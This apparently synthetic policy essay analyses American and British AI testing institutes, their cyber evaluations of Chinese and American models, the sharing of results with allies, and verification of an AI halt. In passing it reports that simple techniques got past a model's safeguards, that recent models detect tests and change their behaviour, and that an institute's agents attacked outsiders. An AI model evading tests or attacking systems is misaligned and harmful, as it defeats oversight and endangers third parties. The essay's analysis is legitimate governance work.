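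### Findings that did not flatter American models

CAISI's later reports include much that a promoter of American AI would have left out. Its headline finding on cost favoured American models in 2025, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available hijacking attack it tried. For the mathematics tests, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. The tone has changed too. The 2025 report had "shortcomings and risks" in its title and opened with praise from Lutnick, while the DeepSeek V4 report has a neutral title and doesn't mention any politicians.

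UK AISI has no duty to promote American industry, and its measurements agree with CAISI's. It found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. UK AISI depends on the same American developers for access, so it isn't wholly neutral. Still, if CAISI had understated GLM-5.2's abilities to please Lutnick, UK AISI would probably have found a stronger model than CAISI did.

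There is more evidence that politics affects what CAISI publishes. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI Action Plan had called for. He also noted that CAISI had lost one leader after four days and another after three months.

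The missing censorship results were some of CAISI's most damaging findings about Chinese models, so their omission is hard to reconcile with the view that it simply wants to make China look bad. Officials may have had diplomatic reasons, or the tests may have been a low priority during the turmoil. In either case, the omission affected what the public learned about Chinese models, though it didn't change any scores.

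### Chinese claims and GLM-5.3

The Chinese government does not seem to have publicly disputed CAISI's methods. Chinese officials do promote their own industry, but in one case they made a more modest claim than CAISI. Two weeks after CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) announced that the model ranked among the world's top open-source models. CAISI had called it "probably the most capable".

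Private testers were more impressed by GLM-5.2 than either institute was. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep each found it on a par with leading American models. They tested how well it could investigate security incidents and find flaws, whereas ExploitBench tests how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack, so the results may all be correct.

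Z.ai's figures for its next model, GLM-5.3, follow the same pattern. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the company put the model ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but behind it on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3* that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's performance on exploitation tests. A score of 54.4 is 2.5 times CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 and 2.2 times the figure in the joint report, so Z.ai's claim is consistent with the low scores the two institutes gave GLM-5.2.

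Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers work for Anthropic, and in their own tests simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells Claude, so someone outside the company should check these results.

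The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). An American government office, an American competitor, a private firm, a Japanese agency and the Chinese developer therefore broadly agree about the model.

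### Outsiders can check only half of the comparison

This agreement was possible because Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. CAISI's testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers in a compressed format called FP8, which Z.ai seems to use for customers. Their report lists the software, settings and token budgets they used. Before testing anything new, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. If Z.ai believed that CAISI had handicapped its model, it could follow the same steps and publish a better score.

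Repeating a test still takes money and access to the same tasks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model would take more. Some of CAISI's tests, including PortBench, are private, so outsiders can't repeat them.

The American half of the comparison is much harder to check. CAISI tested the American models without their filters, and customers can't buy that version. A customer who ran ExploitBench on the public version would probably measure the filters instead of the model's ability. The joint report doesn't name the models, so an outsider doesn't know which ones to try. Secrecy about unreleased products can't be the reason for omitting the names, because the report mentions that public versions exist.

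As a result, the developer or a foreign laboratory can show when CAISI underrates a Chinese model, but only the American developer and a few trusted testers can notice when it overrates an American one, and that developer has no reason to complain. Tests of safeguards are an exception, because they use the version on sale and a customer could repeat them.

### Telling bias from accurate measurement

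A Chinese model's low score is not evidence of bias, because the model may simply be worse. Nor is it enough that other testers get higher scores than CAISI. CAISI acknowledges that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and that applies to American models as well. The informative quantity is the difference between the two shortfalls:

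tilt = (outside score − CAISI's score, for Chinese models) − (outside score − CAISI's score, for American models).

If outside testers score both American and Chinese models four points higher than CAISI does, CAISI is marking strictly but not favouring either group. If they score the Chinese models four points higher and the American models the same, CAISI has probably put less effort into getting the best performance from the Chinese models. To allow this comparison, CAISI would also have to test the public versions of some American models, name them, and publish the scores.

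CAISI could also publish more comparisons between American and Chinese open-weight models, since anyone can repeat the tests on both. It has already compared gpt-oss with three DeepSeek models and with Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat gpt-oss on most benchmarks. CAISI published Kimi's scores anyway, which is some of the best evidence that its testers report what they find.

The scores look sound on present evidence, but the centre's choice of which models to write about is still biased, and more accurate testing would not correct that. Its published assessments since 2025 describe in detail how Chinese models fail, and present American models almost entirely as the standard the Chinese models fall short of.

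In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model, released in October, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither completed the hardest one, and Anthropic has stronger models than Mythos 5, so the American lead of several months seems to have held. This is a harder case for CAISSI because, if it assesses Kimi K3.1 Pro, it will have to choose between comparing it with Mythos 5 and comparing it with a newer model. Both comparisons would be accurate, and a report written to inform rather than to promote would include both.

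## Sharing results with other countries' institutes

UK AISI and CAISI had little reason to hide anything from each other when they tested Kimi K3 together, because the model came from neither country. Sharing is much harder for governments when a foreign institute wants to test an American company's model. The US government interrupted foreign institutes' access to American models twice in 2026, even though it belongs to a group of ten governments and institutions whose institutes have promised to work together.

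### The International Network and its joint tests

The members of the International Network are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The UK government, which became the network's coordinator at the same time, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

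Of the ten members, all but the United States took part in a joint test of AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in detail. Singapore's institute led the work on whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and UK AISI led the work on hacking.

For Singapore's half, the members assembled 158 tasks, 79 on leaks and 79 on fraud. Most came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on subjects such as phishing. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as posting a batch of tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. The tools were imitations, so the agents couldn't affect anyone outside the test.

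The members translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the tests on a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries marked the same records in their own languages. If every task ran in all nine languages on both models, there were 2,844 records to mark.

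The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in how well the models performed. They measured how often the AI judges disagreed with the human markers, and they had to work out how much of a tool's code to translate. Seah and colleagues call the models only A, B, C and D. Leaving out the names makes scientific sense, because a low score in Telugu may reflect the translation more than the model. It probably also made cooperation easier, since no government had to publicly endorse a bad result for another member's company. The exercise therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the members would share a result that alarmed them.

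In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. According to AISI, the guidance mainly covers choosing benchmarks to fit a stated purpose, making results comparable, improving elicitation, and keeping logs and finding bugs. It builds on a NIST publication, so the Americans still influence the network's methods even though they missed the test of agents.

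Two members also published essays relevant to sharing. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but should practise "selective disclosure" with dangerous questions and new jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators who are short of time to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. That is also a good way to decide what to share, because an ally mostly needs the results that would change what it does next.

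### What sharing gives away

An institute can share its methods, its test questions, its results, access to a model, or a warning of danger. The benefits and risks depend on who ends up with the material.

| What the institute shares | What an ally gains | What a competitor gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Comparable tests of its own | Better tests of its own models | Little, unless they include jailbreaks or attack tools |
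| Test questions | The ability to repeat a test | Material to train a model on | Sometimes part of a recipe |
| Results | Knowledge of which models to prepare for | A target, and a hint of what is possible | The name of the best model to try |
| Access to the model | Tests of its own systems and its own worries | Answers to train a model on | The ability itself, if they steal a tester's login |
| Warnings of danger | Time to make repairs | Very little | A hint of where to look, if the warning leaks |

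Methods are the easiest to share, and governments already share them widely. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, as do evaluators in the United States.

Of the results an institute can share, warnings offer the most benefit for the risk. If an American institute had tested the model that reached the hospital's drug pumps, British hospitals would want to know that such an attack had become practical and which server to protect. They would not need the model's name, its score or the transcript. A competitor that intercepted the warning would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model.

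Sharing access to a model is at the other extreme. Allied testers can use the model to check local software that American testers have never seen, which they couldn't do with only a summary of results. But access also exposes the model's answers, which a competitor could use for training, and an unreleased model with reduced safeguards is a very attractive target for theft.

### Two interruptions in 2026

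In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an "is-informed letter", which applies a licence requirement to a particular company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), officials apparently acted because another company had told them that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the safeguards. Researchers at the University of Surrey point out that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so people in allied countries lost access to the models without warning.

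Foreign institutes probably lost access to both models as well. There is no public evidence that UK AISI could use either one during the 18 days of the ban. The letter's wording covered foreign officials as well as foreign customers, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists no exemption for officials. The Commerce Department could have licensed UK AISI separately. It authorised release to specific trusted partners before it lifted the controls, but neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have announced an arrangement for foreign testers. The institute could still use Anthropic's older models, which the letter did not cover, and by 25 July it was running Mythos 5 in the tests that went wrong.

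The second interruption was informal and concerned UK AISI directly. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Comparable American organisations got access, according to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, meanwhile began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

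On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and claimed that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links them to the request.

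The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeats a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They conclude that UK AISI can no longer take its access for granted, which seems right even though it regained it.

Officials had asked only that American testers go first. This is more reasonable than refusing to share at all, but it could easily have the same effect. If American testers use the full 30 days allowed by Executive Order 14409 and the company then launches the model immediately, British testers will get it on the same day as everyone else.

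### Should a country withhold results from its allies?

The case for withholding test results rests on three partly true claims: that the results reveal what a model can do, that this knowledge helps rivals, and that America's lead is worth protecting.

Sharing results often reveals a model's capability only slightly earlier than the public would learn of it anyway, because developers publish their own scores at launch and customers can measure the model from then on. The exception is results obtained with the safeguards turned down, which customers cannot reproduce. An institute can still share such a result without identifying the model, as UK AISI and CAISI did with the American models in their report on Kimi K3.

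Whether revealing a capability helps a rival depends on how much detail the institute shares. A Chinese developer may learn from a score that some kind of attack is now possible and worth training for, but not how to train a model to do it. The model's answers would help much more. But if Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, as Kratsios alleges, it presumably got them through ordinary accounts, without help from a foreign institute.

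A better objection is that an ally might leak. Every additional institute with an account gives thieves another target, and METR's two security incidents show that attackers target evaluators. American officials could reasonably require foreign testers to query the model remotely, limit the number of users and accept an outside security check. But the same risk exists at CAISSI and at private evaluators, so it is a reason to put conditions on everyone's access rather than to exclude foreigners.

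The best open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from the six to ten months that the AI Security Institute measured through most of 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes former Pentagon official Michael Sulmeyer's warning that Beijing may be "closer to developing its own Mythos than many U.S. policymakers hope". If AI soon speeds up its own development, even a four-month lead might be decisive, but that is mainly a reason to guard the models and the methods of training them, since test scores contribute very little to such a lead.

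Defenders also have a use for the lead, because they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Suppose a hospital needs r months to make repairs, its government hears of the danger after a delay of d months, and criminals can download an equally good model after L months. The hospital is then exposed for

d + r − L

months, or not at all if this is negative. Take r to be four months. At the midpoint of the 2025 gap, L was eight, so a three-month delay in warning an ally would still have left a month to spare. At the midpoint of the more recent range, L is five and a half, and the same delay leaves the hospital exposed for six weeks. The 17-day interruption in the autumn would have done no harm under either assumption, but a routine three-month delay would now be dangerous. The calculation is also somewhat optimistic, since criminals may get round the safeguards of the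 original model without waiting for an open-weight one.

A shorter American lead makes secrecy about dangers riskier for an ally. A successful attack on the ally would also harm the United States, because its companies and armed forces depend on allied networks. Secrecy would deprive the United States of a second opinion from a larger institute. The former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

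Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports the official explanation given in September, that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Securing American systems first works for problems found only in those systems, such as a badly configured network, but much less well for flaws in software that is also used in other countries. The software's maker has to publish a fix for all its customers, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to find what changed. A British hospital that had not been warned might then learn of the flaw at the same time as criminals.

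### Standards and foreign regulators

CAISSI also has to be careful with results because it must oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and one of its partners in the network, the European Commission, now regulates American developers. If CAISSI shared a result as a friendly warning, the Commission could use it as evidence against an American company. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly sees its AI lead as a security asset. Officials who think this way could see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

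This is probably the strongest argument for withholding, because the risk to the companies is real and the Commission would be doing its job. CAISI could reduce the risk by sharing results on condition that the recipient uses them only for defence. But a regulator that has learned of a serious danger can hardly ignore it, and it could formally request the same information from the company. UK AISI could keep this condition more easily, since it has no power over releases. If Parliament gave it a veto over them, American officials would have more reason to withhold results from it.

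The duty to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, however, is a reason to share methods, because NIST can only get other countries to adopt American tests by showing them how the tests work. In February the United States joined other countries in publishing a list of agreed practices, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. CAISSI therefore has good reason to share its methods generously while keeping its results to itself, and its conduct so far largely fits that pattern. Other members of the network still benefit, because a sound method is useful whichever country's standard it becomes. But they should check whether a proposed method favours American models before adopting it, given the stated aim of U.S. dominance.

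### Britain and the middle powers

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April 2026 that the country would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments had become interested after UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview that month, which few of these countries could have done themselves. Their interest depended on Britain's early access to models, which Britain does not control. Five months later, the White House briefly stopped Britain from testing new models in advance.

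The plan has since become more specific with Canada. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported the American reversal, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. The governments commit to very little on staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which they will only "explore". They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This is a sensible way to share warnings because the members already have rules for handling secrets. However, it is a poor way to become independent of the United States, which is a member, and it excludes France, Germany and Japan.

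Middle powers don't need American permission to test open-weight models on the day of release, or American models once they are on sale. They can also divide the work by language and subject, as the network did when it tested agents. But they can't make an American developer hand over an unreleased model. The researchers at the University of Surrey propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee from Washington would be worth more than a memorandum with a company, though the administration cited national security in June and could do so again.

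A joint request would have more force than separate ones, because a company that refused it would risk trouble in several markets. It could also suit developers, who would deal with one team of testers instead of nine and have fewer logins to protect. But every participating government would expect to see the results, including those that regulate. McBride considers any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too pessimistic after the October reversal, but Britain would be unwise to base the plan on early access alone.

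### Showing a rival that a halt is real

Sharing results among allies would not help much with an agreement to halt AI development, because the government that most needs convincing is China's, and China is outside the network. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could act as an "honest broker", since neither AI superpower created it, and they want Britain to invest in verification research. The institute could develop tools that both sides might use. Beijing seems less likely to accept its findings, because the institute depends on American developers for access, shares intelligence with Washington and tests Chinese models jointly with CAISSI. CAISSI would be even less acceptable to Beijing now that its staff, according to PBS News,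 informally report to the White House.

Belfield proposed in 2024 that an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could grow out of the network. Under the proposal, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Starting from the network is practical because its members already have testers and common methods. But an agency that began as a club of American allies and controlled access to chips would look to China much like the export controls it already faces. China would probably have to help design the agency from the beginning.

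The IAEA checks nuclear material so that its member states don't have to trust one another. A country that has renounced nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. The agency's inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They look for the loss of an amount that could be enough for a bomb, which for plutonium is eight kilograms. Inspectors work for the agency, not their home governments, and a state can object to a particular inspector. The agency's statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets. The agency publishes its conclusions about states each year but keeps the details of their plants confidential.

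A harder case came up between 1996 and 2002, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways to inspect plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's shape and exact composition were secret, so inspectors could not see ordinary measurements. Engineers designed an "information barrier", a detector sealed inside a device that shows only whether an object passes an agreed test, such as containing more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The owner worries that the device will leak secrets, while the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it. One remedy is to build several identical devices, pick one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take another apart. The three parties built prototypes but never put the system into regular use.

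Something similar could work for AI chips. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is computing. If 1% of the registered chips were secretly training a model, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The method cannot find unregistered chips. The IAEA had the same weakness in Iraq, where inspectors checked the declared material and missed a secret weapons programme until after the 1991 war. The agency then developed wider rights of inspection.

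Hidden chips are somewhat easier to prevent than hidden uranium equipment because the supply chain is more concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of equipment that nuclear suppliers control, but only one to three companies at many steps of advanced chip production. The politics are much harder because a halt would require the two most powerful countries, the United States and China, to accept the strictest inspections. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they currently open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, while countries without nuclear weapons undergo full inspections.

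Inspecting models is also harder than inspecting plutonium because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour in response. Rost argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training records doesn't solve this problem. An inspector would also need to know that the model tested was the one the developer used, which Huawei's centre found difficult to establish even for ordinary source code.

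For these reasons, a halt should rest mainly on checks of chips and training runs. Such a halt would also threaten American secrets less than it first appears to. To confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, Chinese inspectors need to know how much computing a data centre has done, and they can learn that without seeing how well any American model hacks. The conflict returns if the parties want to adjust the limits as AI improves, because they would need to discuss what the latest models can do. They could agree in advance on a few tests and reveal only whether a model had passed a threshold, though a rival would still learn something from that.

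Under such an agreement, national testing institutes such as UK AISI and CAISSI could still prepare their countries' declarations and help inspectors understand the evidence. This would resemble the nuclear system, in which each country runs its own accounting office and international inspectors check its work. The two institutes would have to keep records that a hostile expert could examine, which neither has had to do so far.

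## One institute or several? The argument for separating the jobs

If one institute struggles to reassure the public, keep secrets for the security services and satisfy a rival's inspectors, an obvious remedy is to give those jobs to different bodies. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Verification, gating, threat assessment and reassurance need incompatible relations with developers, the public and foreign states.
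2. A body under this strain neglects the job that is hardest to measure or has the weakest patron.
3. Separate bodies could still get the staff and access they need.

Therefore, governments should separate the jobs.

The claim about incompatible relations is true of only some pairs of jobs. Threat assessment conflicts sharply with reassurance and with verifying a state's compliance, but much less with checking a developer's claim about its model. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the premises, because separating teams inside one institute might relieve the strain at a much lower cost. Most of the disagreement, though, is about neglect, staff and access.

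### Why a strained institute neglects one job

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the measurable tasks more strongly, the worker does more of them, partly by taking time from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

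A simplified example shows how this could happen in a testing institute. Suppose a director has ten weeks of staff time to divide between secret briefings for ministers and reports for the public. Both have diminishing returns, so t weeks of briefings and r weeks of public reports are together worth √t + √r to the country. The best division is five weeks each, and a conscientious director whom nobody rewards for either would choose it. But ministers read the briefings and can tell good ones from bad, while they hardly notice the public reports. If their approval gives the briefings an extra weight of m, the director will maximise

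(1 + m)√t + √r,

which means spending (1 + m)² times as long on briefings as on public reports.

| Extra weight on briefings (m) | Weeks on briefings | Weeks on public reports | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

When m is 2, the public gets one week of work instead of five, although nobody has told the director to neglect the public. The total value falls by only about a tenth, because the extra briefings also have some value. Ministers see better briefings and have no reason to suspect a problem.

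Holmström and Milgrom suggest either rewarding both tasks weakly or dividing the work. An employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. In the example, a separate director of public reports would keep five weeks of staff time no matter how much ministers praised the briefings.

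That works only as long as ministers keep paying for the five weeks. They could instead give nine tenths of the money to the body that briefs them. The legal scholar Eric Biber raised this kind of difficulty in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), an article on American agencies with several goals. He agreed that such agencies tend to neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with their main business. But he warned that splitting an agency can pass the conflict to whoever has to reconcile the new agencies. He also considered giving a second agency the right to comment on or block the first one's decisions.

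Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole reached a similar conclusion in 1999 from a different starting point. Officials seldom earn large bonuses, so in their model they work hard to build a reputation for talent. Each extra task adds more luck to the overall result, so observers learn less from it about the official. Suppose talent and the luck in each task vary equally, and observers see only the overall result. They will credit talent with half of an unexpectedly good result if the official has one task, but only a fifth if the official has four, so extra tasks reduce what the official gains from effort. The problem is worse if outsiders don't know which task an agency was trying to do, because an institute with four jobs can answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other three.

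Of the four jobs, public reassurance is the most likely to suffer. It is very hard to measure whether people's confidence is justified, and no office in Whitehall or the White House asks for a weekly report on the public's behalf. Threat assessment is also hard to measure, because when an expected attack doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented it or may have been wrong. But the ministers and intelligence agencies who want threat assessments also control budgets.

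CAISI's record fits this prediction, since it published assessments of Chinese models and hardly anything on American ones. This is not very strong evidence, though, because officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication. If so, its director was following an instruction rather than drifting into neglect, and a separate public body under the same officials could have received the same instruction. UK AISI is evidence against the prediction, because it also has several jobs but publishes a good deal about named models. Strain seems to make neglect more likely but not inevitable, and much depends on what ministers will tolerate.

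### Three American separations

The United States has split up agencies for similar reasons. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the reactors. It first tried to separate the two jobs internally. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported straight to the commissioners, but the same commissioners were still responsible for promotion. In the mid-1960s scientists working for the commission updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that such an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission did not release the results until 1973, after critics invoked the Freedom of Information Act.

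Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave research, promotion and nuclear weapons to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. The regulator no longer had an official reason to want more reactors, but it inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff, rules and habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found evidence that the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation.

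The split also left out the weapons plants, which the Department of Energy continued to police itself. Serious contamination came to light at several of them, and in 1988 Congress created an outside board to advise on their safety. Supporters of nuclear power later complained that the new regulator was too cautious. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Separating regulation from promotion may replace a regulator that blocks too little with one that blocks too much, because the new regulator has no stake in the industry's success.

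The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, is closer to Holmström and Milgrom's model. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and enforced safety rules on the rigs. Its revenue work was easier to measure than its safety work, because nobody can count the blowouts that inspectors prevent. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service to be split up, and by October 2011 three separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

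Safety inspectors no longer shared an agency with the people who collected the money. But all three offices still answered to the interior secretary, although a presidential commission had wanted the safety agency to be better protected from politics. The new structure also didn't give the inspectors better skills. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement. Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation, doubts that combining the jobs was the main problem. He argues that the service was largely doing what Congress and successive presidents wanted, which was to expand drilling. If he is right, splitting the agency could not have removed the main cause.

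The third separation was between accident investigation and regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Because investigators sometimes have to conclude that the FAA's own rules or air traffic controllers contributed to a crash, Congress made the board fully independent from 1975.

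The board gets good access without being the regulator. It can compel evidence, and manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers, who help gather facts but do not write the conclusions. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to be guarded. The board publishes its findings but can only recommend changes. In 1996, after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people, it recommended that the FAA act on flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The FAA did not issue its main rule on this until 2008.

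This separation seems to have worked best of the three. It also cost little, since the board has roughly 400 staff and the FAA has more than 40,000. The board reviews what went wrong, with a legal right to the records, and does not certify aircraft or repeat the FAA's tests. AI testing has no such body, so when UK AISI's agents attacked outsiders in July, the institute had to choose its own reviewer, and it chose one that it helps to fund.

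These cases can't show that separation usually helps. All three followed disasters or long controversies, and few people write histories of combined agencies that did well. The new safety bodies also all had some legal power over the companies they dealt with. The nuclear regulator could refuse a licence, the offshore bureau could stop work on a rig, and the accident board could issue a subpoena. The British and American testing institutes depend on developers' consent, so developers might refuse to talk to a new AI body.

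### Few experts and one trusted door

The premise about staff and access is the weakest part of the argument. A laboratory needs people to run secure computers, build tests and develop elicitation tools before it can evaluate a model. Suppose a government can hire 60 suitable experts, and every laboratory needs 15 of them for this basic work. One laboratory would have 45 people left to study models, two would have 30 between them, and four would have none. The real numbers may be less extreme, and open-source tools reduce the basic work, but CAISI was already small before anyone proposed dividing it.

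Separate bodies can share a laboratory, as the nuclear case shows. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays the Department of Energy's national laboratories for much of its research, so it did not have to duplicate them after the split. The drawback is that the regulator relies partly on scientists whose main sponsor promotes nuclear power. For AI, a shared laboratory would still be much better than four weak ones.

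Developers also prefer to deal with one office, because each additional tester takes up more of their engineers' time and adds to the risk of a leak. Several American proposals would concentrate the work for similar reasons. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the government's centre of technical AI expertise and its lead agency on AI risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further, proposing an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", that would test models and also send warnings directly to the president in an emergency. Its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks. A president deciding what to do about a dangerous model could then hear from the people who had tested it. But an adviser who sees the president every week may care much more about the president's questions than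 about the public's.

The United States no longer relies on one institute to test AI models. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA, the Treasury and the cyber defence agency leading roles in testing models for hacking, while the centre kept its own agreements with developers. The government has therefore separated some of the work, though hardly in the way the theory recommends. It added agencies to testing for hacking, the job with the strongest backers, but none to public reassurance.

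The objection that separate institutes would duplicate tests is weaker. If one team misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time, two fully independent teams will both miss it only 4% of the time. Real teams share methods and would often miss the same things, so the gain would be smaller. The agreement between UK AISI and CAISI about GLM-5.2 was still useful because it made bias less likely. The objection is much stronger when a developer allows three weeks for testing and each team needs the same engineers for two of them. A government could reserve the second test for the few models that matter most.

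Lost information is harder to deal with. In the hospital example, suppose that a public body tests the model with its safeguards on, finds that it refuses to attack anything, and publishes a clean report. Suppose also that a secret body knows from intelligence that one criminal group can bypass those safeguards. The public body tested competently and reported honestly, but its report is badly misleading. Someone in a single institute would probably have noticed the problem. The secret body could ask the public one to hold back its report without giving a reason, but the delay itself could reveal the secret.

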